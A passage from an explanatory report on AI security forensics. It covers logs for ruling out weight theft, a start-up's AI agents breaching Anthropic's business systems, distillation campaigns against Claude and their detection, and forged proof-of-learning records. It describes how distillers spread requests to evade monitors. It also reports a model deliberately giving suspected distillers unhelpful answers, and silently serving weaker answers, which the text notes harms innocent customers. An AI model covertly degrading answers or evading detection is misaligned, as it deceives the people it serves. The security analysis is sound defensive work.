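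OpenAI could support this statement fairly well if its logs identify everyone who reads the weights, because it knows whose account to search. The engineer joined in July 2025, so the search would have to cover about 15 months. Because of the word "inappropriately", the statement could be true even if he read weights that his job allowed him to read. Ding's job allowed him to open most of what he took, so the search should include permitted reads.

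The statement also doesn't cover conversations in the room, which the device was built to record. The room had no security camera when someone installed the device, and the device's stored data was encrypted and inaccessible, according to The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*. OpenAI could have perfect records of its weights and still not know which research plans the device had recorded.

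**Cathedral at Anthropic, October 2026.** *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) recounts how Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software in under 12 hours. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that the agents reached salaries, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said the agents did not reach the weights, the source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

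TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The monitoring seems to have missed the rest. This weakens Anthropic's statement that it had no indication of anyone else using the same flaws, unless it has since searched its older logs for the methods Cathedral used. Its statement about the weights could be much stronger if they are on a separate network with its own egress and key records.

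Cathedral's report gave Anthropic an unusual chance to test its logs because Cathedral, unlike an ordinary intruder, could provide a list of its actions. Anthropic could then look for each one in its records. Any missing action would reveal a gap that someone else might have used. But the test wouldn't cover actions Cathedral left off the list, and Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. It also sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in making the breach sound serious.

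### Records for a sound negative finding

To conclude that the weights did not leave, an investigator has to consider every copy and every way a copy could have left. Answering each question below requires its own records.

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Where was each copy? | Inventory of checkpoints, backups and partners' copies, with hashes |
| Who read a copy? | File reads, with byte counts and destinations |
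| Where could someone decrypt it? | Key releases, with both approvals |
| How much data left the network? | Running totals from separate network equipment |
| Did answers contain hidden data? | Complete inference log and results of recomputation |
| Could someone have carried a copy out? | Door records, inventory of drives and records of USB use |
| Are the logs complete and unaltered? | Root hashes held by outsiders and regular signals from each logger |

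The records must go back to before the intruder could first have entered, which may be long before anyone noticed. A company may have to revise an early reassurance, as the two notices from Fireworks showed, so when it gives one, it should state which logs it has searched so far.

If a dummy checkpoint copied along the intruder's route doesn't appear in the logs, their silence about the real weights means very little.

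A useful finding states the period and systems covered and the smallest theft that the records could have revealed. For an unreleased one-terabyte model, it might read: "Between 1 September and 20 October, nobody read any of the 14 copies without approval. Eight gigabytes left the protected network, and the model would take up 10 gigabytes even if compressed a hundredfold." The developer of a public model can't use the volume of outgoing data to rule out theft, because servers that send out a terabyte of answers a day send 10 gigabytes in about 14 minutes. The developer has to recompute a sample of those answers and state how much hidden data its verifier could have missed.

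## Can inference logs reveal that a rival is copying a model?

A rival can copy a public model by distillation, which requires only the model's ordinary answers, not weights hidden in them. The developer's inference log should record every request the rival sent, but each request may look like normal use.

### Why one request looks innocent

Distillation trains a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* dates the idea to 2006, when Rich Caruana's team trained a small model on labels produced by a larger one. In 2019, the AI company Hugging Face used distillation to build DistilBERT, which was 40% smaller than Google's BERT but achieved 97% of its performance. In October 2024, OpenAI was still encouraging developers to distill its models through its own API.

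Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, associates unauthorised distillation with covert or indirect access and breaches of the developer's terms of use. The technique is the same as in authorised distillation, so two customers could send identical requests, only one of them with permission to train on the answers, and the log entries would look the same.

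Distillers want a model's reasoning trace as well as its final answers. The trace is the set of intermediate steps that many models write out before answering, and it can contain information that the answer omits. Developers now hide or summarise these traces, so distillers look for ways to make the model reveal them. Distillers can also ask the teacher model to grade the student model's work and use the grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of examples.

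Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a sample prompt similar to ones that distillers sent to Claude. In it, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with real data and complete reasoning. A consultant might regularly send the same prompt for legitimate work. It was evidence of distillation only because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

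### Which fields expose a campaign

A developer has to compare records from different accounts to find such a pattern. The signs in the table below come mainly from Anthropic's disclosures and advice from US security agencies, summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The innocent explanations are invented examples.

| Field | Possible sign of a campaign | Innocent explanation |
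|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Many accounts use the same card | A company pays for its staff |
| IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) | Accounts under unrelated names share addresses | A university has one network |
| Timing | Requests continue day and night, or accounts take turns | A company runs an automated job |
| Prompt template | Thousands of requests contain the same fixed text | A popular app adds its own instructions |
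| Topic | Nearly all requests concern one valuable skill | The customer is a software firm |
| Request metadata (technical details sent with the request) | The same identifiers recur across accounts | Customers use the same software |
| Usage | A new subscription reaches its limit at once | A customer has an urgent project |

An innocent explanation is less likely when accounts match on several log fields. 200 accounts may share an IP address because their users are at the same university, but that wouldn't explain why they also share a payment card and send the same prompt at three in the morning.

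A campaign's range of topics is harder to judge from one account, because the campaign can divide them among many. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) simulates a campaign that gives each surviving account a daily quota of new subject areas. The developer can see the full range only by combining the accounts' records.

### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

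Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. The three companies used proxy services, which open accounts elsewhere and resell access. One service managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills it sought | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that would pass Chinese censorship | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata traced to specific researchers |
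| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

In the DeepSeek case, the payments and timing connected the accounts to one another, but only the metadata connected them to DeepSeek. Moonshot used several types of account, which made it harder to recognise them as one operation.

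Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Many legitimate customers also switch quickly to new models, so the campaign's match with MiniMax's product plans is better evidence.

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 667 per account. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the campaigns lasted weeks to months, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Over 60 days, 667 exchanges would be about 11 a day, which is normal use for an office worker.

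Limiting each account's requests would therefore do little to stop the copying. A limit of 100 requests a day would not affect the average account. A limit of five would annoy many honest customers, and the distillers could still collect 16 million answers in 60 days by using about 53,000 accounts instead of 24,000.

The average hides large differences. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 requests each, and a limit on individual accounts would have been more useful against Moonshot.

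### Later campaigns, larger and quieter

In June 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, according to Techzine. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. It described more than 3,500 accounts at the campaign's peak and a separate pool of nearly 5,000. The June and September figures may cover different periods and groups of accounts, so they don't show how fast the campaign grew.

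The September report also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of relaying their customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model, but Claude wrote the answers, and the companies saved exchanges for training. The phone maker Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' past conversations through Claude for the same purpose. The number of requests per account varied enormously.

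| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relayed customers, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Alibaba's accounts stood out because they sent so many requests and put the same prompt in each one to make Claude write out its reasoning. Moonshot's relay sent only six requests a day per account, without a repeated prompt and on subjects chosen by real customers, so its accounts could pass for those customers.

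OpenAI and Google have also reported campaigns. According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, OpenAI said that Chinese actors had tried to recreate its whole training process through ChatGPT. Khilar's *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites Google's report of a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts. That is less than a tenth of what Alibaba allegedly sent Anthropic on its busiest day, but the number of prompts is a poor measure of what each campaign's operators learned.

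### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

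According to the agencies, the companies spread requests across developers' own APIs, cloud providers and aggregators, which offer many developers' models through one service. If one route blocks them, their software switches to another. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams.

The agencies recommend three immediate actions: monitoring for unusual accounts and behaviour, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing information between companies. As part of monitoring, they advise comparing an account's usage with its subscription type. A personal subscription with as much traffic as a large company's deserves a closer look, even if every prompt seems harmless.

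The advisory lists the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly distilled and the skills they sought, but not the records that support each accusation. One of its date ranges also appears to be wrong. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. This may just be a careless error, but an outsider could resolve the discrepancy with a few dated log entries.

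### Why checking accounts one at a time fails

Early research tried to detect distillers by their unusual queries. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measured how far each new query was from the same account's earlier ones and raised an alarm when those distances stopped following the pattern of normal use. A program that systematically explores a model tends to space its queries differently from a person who wants help with something.

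*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) extends this idea to a window of traffic from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. The detector converts the queries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares the window with past normal traffic, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether any individual query is malicious. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out that a distiller can spread queries over many accounts to defeat detectors that examine one account at a time.

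False alarms are as much of a problem here as in monitoring employees. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. Its detector flags 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 24,000 | 22,800 |
| Innocent | 9,976,000 | 99,760 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 122,560 |

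Only 22,800 of the 122,560 flagged accounts, or about 19%, are fraudulent. If the developer banned every flagged account, it would ban more than four innocent customers for each distiller.

Grouping the accounts can help a great deal. Suppose the developer can use payment details and IP addresses to sort all 10 million accounts into groups of 50, and that the fraudulent accounts fill 480 of those groups. The developer investigates any group with at least five flagged accounts. The fraudulent groups average 47 or 48 flagged accounts, so the developer finds practically all of them. Innocent groups average half a flagged account, and only about 29 of the 199,520 would reach five by chance. About 94% of the groups under investigation would therefore be fraudulent. Raising the threshold to ten would remove practically all the innocent groups and still catch the fraudulent ones.

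This calculation assumes that false alarms on innocent accounts are independent, which is often untrue. If a company runs the same test on a model from 50 accounts, whatever makes one look suspicious will probably make all 50 look suspicious.

### How well group detection works

Khilar, an independent researcher, tested group detection on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In each test, 50 accounts shared a distillation campaign of about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 per account. The detector searched for a group of accounts whose topics differed from normal traffic in the same way. It then compared that group with the most coordinated groups from past weeks, because ordinary users also act together. For example, students with the same homework may send hundreds of similar questions in one evening.

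On 17 weeks of data that Khilar had not used to design the system, three versions of the detector caught campaigns built from a public set of maths problems in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, detectors that examined accounts individually caught such campaigns at most 1% of the time.

When the campaign mixed in an equal number of ordinary prompts, two of the three versions never detected it. The third still detected it in 50% to 96% of weeks, because it gives little weight to how unusual each account is and relies mainly on whether the accounts are unusual in the same direction.

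The results are less encouraging for a large developer. The campaign's accounts made up 14% to 50% of those being monitored. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that worked well with few false alarms. In the hypothetical example above, the fraudulent accounts are 0.24% of the total.

Khilar also simulated honest groups that used three or ten accounts to run a standard maths test on the model. One version of the detector flagged these groups in 87% to 88% of weeks, slightly more often than it flagged the distillers. The queries of a customer comparing models before buying one can look the same as those of a rival copying a model.

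When that version did raise an alarm during a campaign, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were distillers, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so the developer still has to find the rest.

Khilar's *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) does this with two timestamps, one for when a request arrives and one for when the answer finishes. A typical distillation program waits for one answer before it sends the next request. If eight copies of the program share 40 accounts, about eight accounts are busy at any moment, and the accounts take turns. Khilar measures this with a ratio:

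R = Var(N) / [Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + … + Var(Xₘ)]

Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has in progress, N is the total for all m accounts, and Var means variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. Suppose each of the 40 accounts is busy 20% of the time with one request. Each account then has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the 40 variances add up to 6.4. If the accounts belong to 40 unrelated customers, the variance of the total is also 6.4, so R is 1. If exactly eight of the accounts are busy at any moment, the total never changes and R is 0.

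Programs choose accounts in different ways, so R is one of several measures. Starting with 20% of a group's accounts, Khilar ranked all other accounts by how closely their timing matched that of the starting accounts. For four kinds of group, a randomly chosen member ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 92% to 100% of the time, after no more than 20 minutes of traffic. This method doesn't require reading prompts, so it could help with relayed customers if something else identifies the first few accounts.

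One of the four groups was a simulated company that legitimately spread its work over several of its own accounts. Khilar included it because its timing looks exactly like a campaign's, and concludes that timing can show that accounts share software but not why they share it.

### What developers say they catch

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. It said distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before, and that its system had a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

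With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per account, the hypothetical detector would flag 9,976 innocent accounts instead of 99,760, and about 70% of flagged accounts would be fraudulent. But The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* links the 0.1% figure to a classifier that blocks extraction attempts, so it may be a rate per request. If so, and if the classifier's errors were independent, an innocent customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

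The drop in extracted tokens applies only to Anthropic's own platform. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* cautions that the distillers may have moved to other providers. It also reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. This makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but an innocent customer could also be charged for a blocked request.

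OpenAI has concentrated on making hidden reasoning harder to extract. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered protected reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra, but in only 0.2% against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which has updated safeguards. The lower recovery rate makes each account less valuable to a distiller, whether or not the logs expose that account.

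### From a group of accounts to a named company

Finding a group of fraudulent accounts doesn't show who is using them. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies bought access from the same proxy services. An investigator who assigned every request from a shared account to Alibaba would blame it for other companies' requests and overstate its total. The evidence has to identify the sender of each request, or at least of each batch.

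IP addresses may identify only the proxy service, which is why the metadata was so important in February. Anthropic doesn't specify which metadata it used, so outsiders can't judge how strongly it points to a particular researcher or how easily someone else could have imitated it. Anthropic says industry partners corroborated its findings in some cases, but the public can't examine their records either.

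Publishing the full logs and an exact list of clues would expose other customers' information and help distillers avoid leaving the same clues. A developer could instead let an independent auditor examine the records in private. If outsiders already held root hashes of the inference log, the auditor could also confirm that nobody had changed the entries after the accusation.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in October. China's commerce ministry denied the US agencies' allegations and said that American companies had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the accusations false.

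Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* describes a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 research papers, patents and other documents. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese representatives called distillation a common technique and said they were willing to intervene in cases of proven theft. It is unclear what they would accept as proof when the accuser holds the logs.

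The documents are useful because they don't depend on an American company's records. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in 2024 how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. This shows that Chinese researchers have trained on American models' outputs, but it doesn't prove that any company ran a covert campaign.

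Another approach is to compare the models themselves. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that researchers found striking similarities between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the hidden reasoning of two American models, but stressed that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

### What companies gain by sharing indicators

A distiller who uses several providers leaves only part of the evidence with each. According to Anthropic, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) collected answers on cybersecurity problems from another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Anthropic's log would contain the grading requests, and the other company's would contain the original questions. Either log could look like ordinary software testing until someone combined the two.

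Companies can connect such cases without exchanging entire logs. One company can share an indicator, such as a suspicious IP address or the fixed part of a prompt, and the others can search their own records for it. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. The US agencies want API aggregators to take part too, because some of them automatically remove details that identify users.

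Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly lists a university's IP address, several others may restrict its students. Each shared indicator should have a source, a date and a level of confidence, so that recipients can check it against their own records and remove it if the company that shared it withdraws it. The date matters because an IP address that belonged to a proxy service may belong to a household a few months later.

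### Should suspects get worse answers?

A developer that suspects an account can ban it, ask for proof of identity or keep serving it. A ban is simple, but the distiller then knows that the developer has found the account. Just Security notes that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

According to Help Net Security, the US agencies recommend a less visible response, in which developers limit the depth of reasoning that suspected distillers receive, vary the style of the answers, or switch these users to a weaker model without telling them. Developers can also present correct information through different lines of reasoning. These measures could leave distillers still paying for training data that has become less useful.

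Techzine reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 already does something similar. When it detects a distillation attempt, it hides how it reached its answer and is deliberately unhelpful.

The risk to innocent customers depends on how sure the developer is that the accounts it flags are copying its model. If the hypothetical developer silently switched all its flagged accounts to a weaker model, 99,760 innocent customers would receive worse answers than they had paid for. Some might rely on those answers to write software or analyse medical data. They couldn't appeal because they wouldn't know about the switch.

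Silently giving suspected copiers worse answers also makes the detector harder to improve. A customer who wrongly loses access will complain, which alerts the developer to the mistake, but one who gets slightly worse answers will probably just think the model is bad. The developer would hear of fewer false alarms and might conclude that its detector was more accurate than it is.

Distillers may be the first to notice a drop in the quality of a model's answers. The US agencies say that distillers have sophisticated ways to test the answers they collect and detect countermeasures. They can then switch to another account, while an innocent customer may go on using the weaker model for months.

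A developer that follows this advice should at least reserve it for cases with strong evidence from several fields. Its log should record which model actually answered, what the system changed and which rule triggered the change. Otherwise the log will be misleading, and the developer won't be able to find and compensate the customers it wronged. In doubtful cases, asking for proof of identity is fairer because the customer can respond. Anthropic uses such checks when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail them.

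### How much does distillation explain?

An inference log can show how many answers a rival collected, but not how much the rival's model improved. Klein told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", although Anthropic could not quantify them precisely. In a commentary first published by Lawfare, Bahrad Sokhansanj argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models. Sources in the Chinese industry told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs also explain the industry's progress.

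The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a copied model has improved. Khilar trained a very small model on question-and-answer pairs like those a campaign would collect, and tested it on school maths problems. Its score rose by 7.5 percentage points after 1,000 pairs and by 15.9 after 10,000, so ten times as much data only about doubled the gain. The test covered only one model, which began with almost no skill at maths, and the answers came from existing datasets instead of a live teacher model. Still, the result suggests that early exchanges can improve a model much more than later ones. By the end of the first week, when the detector usually raised its alarm, the campaign had already gained 8.8 points.

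RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models much worse. Broader policy may be necessary. Better logs could support such policies by helping identify who is responsible, but they wouldn't make a leading model's answers any less valuable to a rival.

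A rival can also get a model's answers without sending any requests. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies have bought records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services that customers used to reach Claude. It also says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect users' exchanges.

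In such cases the requests are genuine, because real people wrote them for their own purposes. Anthropic's log would contain the exchange and the account of the app or routing service that sent the request, but the later sale to SenseTime could appear only in the seller's or buyer's records.

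## Can training records prove who made a model?

Suppose a rival releases a model whose weights closely match a developer's own, and each company says it trained them. Both have the weights, so having them doesn't prove who did the training. The real developer should also have records that someone who stole only the finished weights would lack, such as earlier checkpoints, the settings of the run, and the order in which the run used the training data. These records can serve as proof only if an outsider can check them and a thief can't fake them.

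### A dispute in Seoul

The South Korean start-up Upstage was competing in a government project that required teams to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, the head of another start-up, publicly claimed that Upstage had built its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which help keep the values inside a model within a stable range.

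The next day, Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, and streamed the session on YouTube. According to Digital Today, Upstage argued that the disputed weights make up about 0.0004% of the model and that their similarity was a statistical illusion.

Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm weights typically start at 1, and many stay fairly close to it. Two unrelated lists that each average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.18, have a cosine similarity of about 1 / (1 + 0.18²), or 97%. Their Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, would be close to zero. Upstage repeated the comparison with Pearson correlation and found that the patterns did not match, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*.

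Ko apologised on 3 January. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends* says the dispute showed that there was no agreed procedure for checking such claims. Upstage chose which records to show, and none of these accounts describes an outsider repeating any of the training. Those records were enough to answer a weak accusation, but a company that had stolen a model could also present convincing graphs.

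### Repeating part of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a procedure that doesn't rely on the developer's word. During training, the developer does the following:

1. It saves the random starting weights and records how it generated them.
2. At each training step, it records which examples the program used, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the step moves the weights.
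3. Every k steps, it saves a checkpoint.
4. It encrypts these records so that only the verifier can read them, signs them, and publishes them or their signature with a date.

In a dispute, the verifier loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the next k steps with the recorded data and settings, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. The developer passes if the two are close enough:

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

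Wₜ₊ₖ is the saved checkpoint, W′ₜ₊ₖ is the verifier's version, d is the distance between them, and δ is the tolerance. To save computing power, the verifier repeats only the intervals in which the weights changed most, because Jia and colleagues expected a forger to need large jumps in the weights.

The verifier also tests whether the starting weights look random. Otherwise, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, record those steps accurately, and claim that the stolen weights were randomly generated. In experiments with two small image models, the test could detect that weights were no longer random after an average of seven training steps for one model and a single step for the other. A developer who starts from an existing model has to supply a proof for that model too.

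For a large language model, the computing would be affordable but the storage might not be. Suppose a run takes 500,000 steps and reads its data once, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Repeating five of the 500 intervals would take 1% of the original computing, or about $780,000 for a run that cost $78 million, and the verifier would see 1% of the data. But the developer would have to keep 500 checkpoints, or 500 terabytes if each is one terabyte.

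### Why the verifier must allow for error

Repeating a training step rarely gives exactly the same weights, because of rounding differences that also complicate inference verification. These differences cause more trouble in training because they accumulate as each step builds on the previous one.

Jia and colleagues measured how far a model drifts from the original when its training is repeated, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two separately trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating an entire run of 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and data order, gave an error of 0.955 for the smaller image model, so the copy was almost as far from the original as a separately trained model would be.

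Software settings that force repeatable calculations reduced the error to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered the model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not help with the larger model. The verifier therefore has to check short intervals and accept small differences.

### Forging a proof inside the tolerance

A year later, largely the same team showed how to exploit that tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes a thief who has the final weights but no record of the training. The thief generates random starting weights, draws a straight line from them to the stolen ones, and uses closely spaced points along the line as fake checkpoints. The thief then records a learning rate of almost zero and can list any data as the training data.

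When the verifier repeats the steps, the weights hardly move because the learning rate is tiny. The next fake checkpoint is also very close to the starting one, so the difference between it and the verifier's result is within the tolerance. The invented example below shows this for a single weight.

| | Honest record | Forged record |
|---|---|---|
| Change between saved checkpoints | 0.050 | 0.002 |
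| Change when the verifier repeats the steps | 0.047 | 0.000 |
| Difference | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Result with a fixed tolerance of 0.008 | Pass | Pass |
| Result if the difference must be less than the smaller change | Pass | Fail |

The forgery needs no training. Each fake update takes less computation than running the model once on an example, and the forged proofs passed even when the verifier checked every interval. Zhang and colleagues published an earlier attack in 2021 that needed more computation and worked only if the thief could choose how many steps separated the checkpoints, so the verifier should choose that number.

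A second forgery by Fang and colleagues works against a verifier that checks only the five largest updates in each pass through the data. The thief performs five large, genuine updates per pass and invents the rest, so the verifier checks only the genuine ones.

Fang and colleagues suggest tying the tolerance to the size of the update, and the last row of the table is a version of this fix. It stopped all the attacks known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop others. They concluded that a provably secure version of proof-of-learning requires a better understanding of how training works.

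Researchers did not find a way to construct a genuine training path to stolen weights with little computation. When they trained the same small image model repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random choices, the final weights were far apart. Two companies are therefore very unlikely to reach nearly identical weights independently. But a thief already has the final weights, and we don't yet know whether having them makes it easier to construct a training path that leads to them.

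Some later work narrows the goal. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) assumes a rational attacker, who cheats only when it is profitable. That assumption is less reassuring when the attacker could gain a model that cost $78 million to train. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) instead looks for key differences between honest and forged training records, so that a patent office or court could detect a forgery.

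### Checking which data went in

A forged record can also misstate a model's training data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that two conflicting records that pass verification would imply that a developer both did and did not use the same examples.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes proof-of-training-data, a procedure for convincing a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights. It adds two main checks to the saved checkpoints. The developer must commit to its random seed before training, so it can't choose a convenient one later. The verifier also tests whether the model briefly became unusually good at predicting the examples it had supposedly just been trained on.

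For example, if the record shows that the model was trained on a certain article between checkpoints 40 and 41, checkpoint 41 should predict that article better than checkpoint 40 did. Some of the improvement should fade by checkpoint 45. A forger who attaches random articles to invented checkpoints will struggle to reproduce this pattern. In experiments, the checks by Choi and colleagues caught all the attacks then known from proof-of-learning research.

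The developer has to show the verifier the full record of the training run, including the data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, suggests using proof-of-learning to check that a developer used only the trust's data. It acknowledges that companies might be reluctant to reveal their checkpoints. In an ownership dispute, the developer would hand over much of the know-how it was trying to protect.

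Reinforcement learning causes a further difficulty. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that developers commit to their settings and training batches before a run begins, but notes that this doesn't easily extend to reinforcement learning, where some of the data don't exist yet. A developer could instead commit to each batch as soon as the model has produced it. This would prevent the developer from changing the data after a dispute began, but not from selecting convenient answers during training.

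### Can a developer prove its training in secret?

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it had trained a model on a particular dataset while keeping the weights and data secret. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, says this is much harder than proving that a model gave a particular answer, because training takes many more steps and each depends on the one before.

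In 2023, practical proofs of training handled only very simple models, such as logistic regression. A 2024 system called Kaizen could prove the training of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, at about 15 minutes per step. At that rate, proving a run of 78,000 steps would take more than two years, and a large language model requires far more computing per step.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) avoids the problem by proving less. The developer first commits to a finished model. An auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. Because the developer sees the text only after committing, it can't adjust the model to do well on that text.

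| Proof | Model | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|
| One training step, with Kaizen | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| Score on a test text, with zkLLMPoT | Language models with 1.1 billion to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds |
| Score on a test text, with zkLLMPoT | Language model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

The zkLLMPoT times cover the model's main operations on a 512-token text, and checking the proof takes less than half a second. These times don't depend on how long training lasted, because the proof doesn't include any of the training.

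The proof can't show who made the model, because a thief could commit to the stolen weights and prove exactly the same score. Liang and colleagues designed their method to let outsiders check a developer's claims about what a model can do. Proving the full training of a large language model remains impractical.

### The order of the data as evidence

A different approach uses a trace that training leaves in the weights. Language models tend to memorize recent training examples slightly better than older ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compare this to a palimpsest, a reused parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible. If a rival's model also tends to have memorized the developer's later examples better than the earlier ones, the rival has probably copied the developer's model.

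The null hypothesis, the assumption the test is meant to disprove, is that the rival's model is statistically independent of the developer's training run. This can be true even if the rival used the same data. Two companies might both train on Wikipedia, but if each shuffled the articles separately, one company's order should be unrelated to what the other's model memorized.

The developer asks the suspect model how likely it considers each training example. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so the developer subtracts the score from an independent reference model. It then compares the results with the training order:

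φ = ρ(log[μ(x) / μ₀(x)], t)

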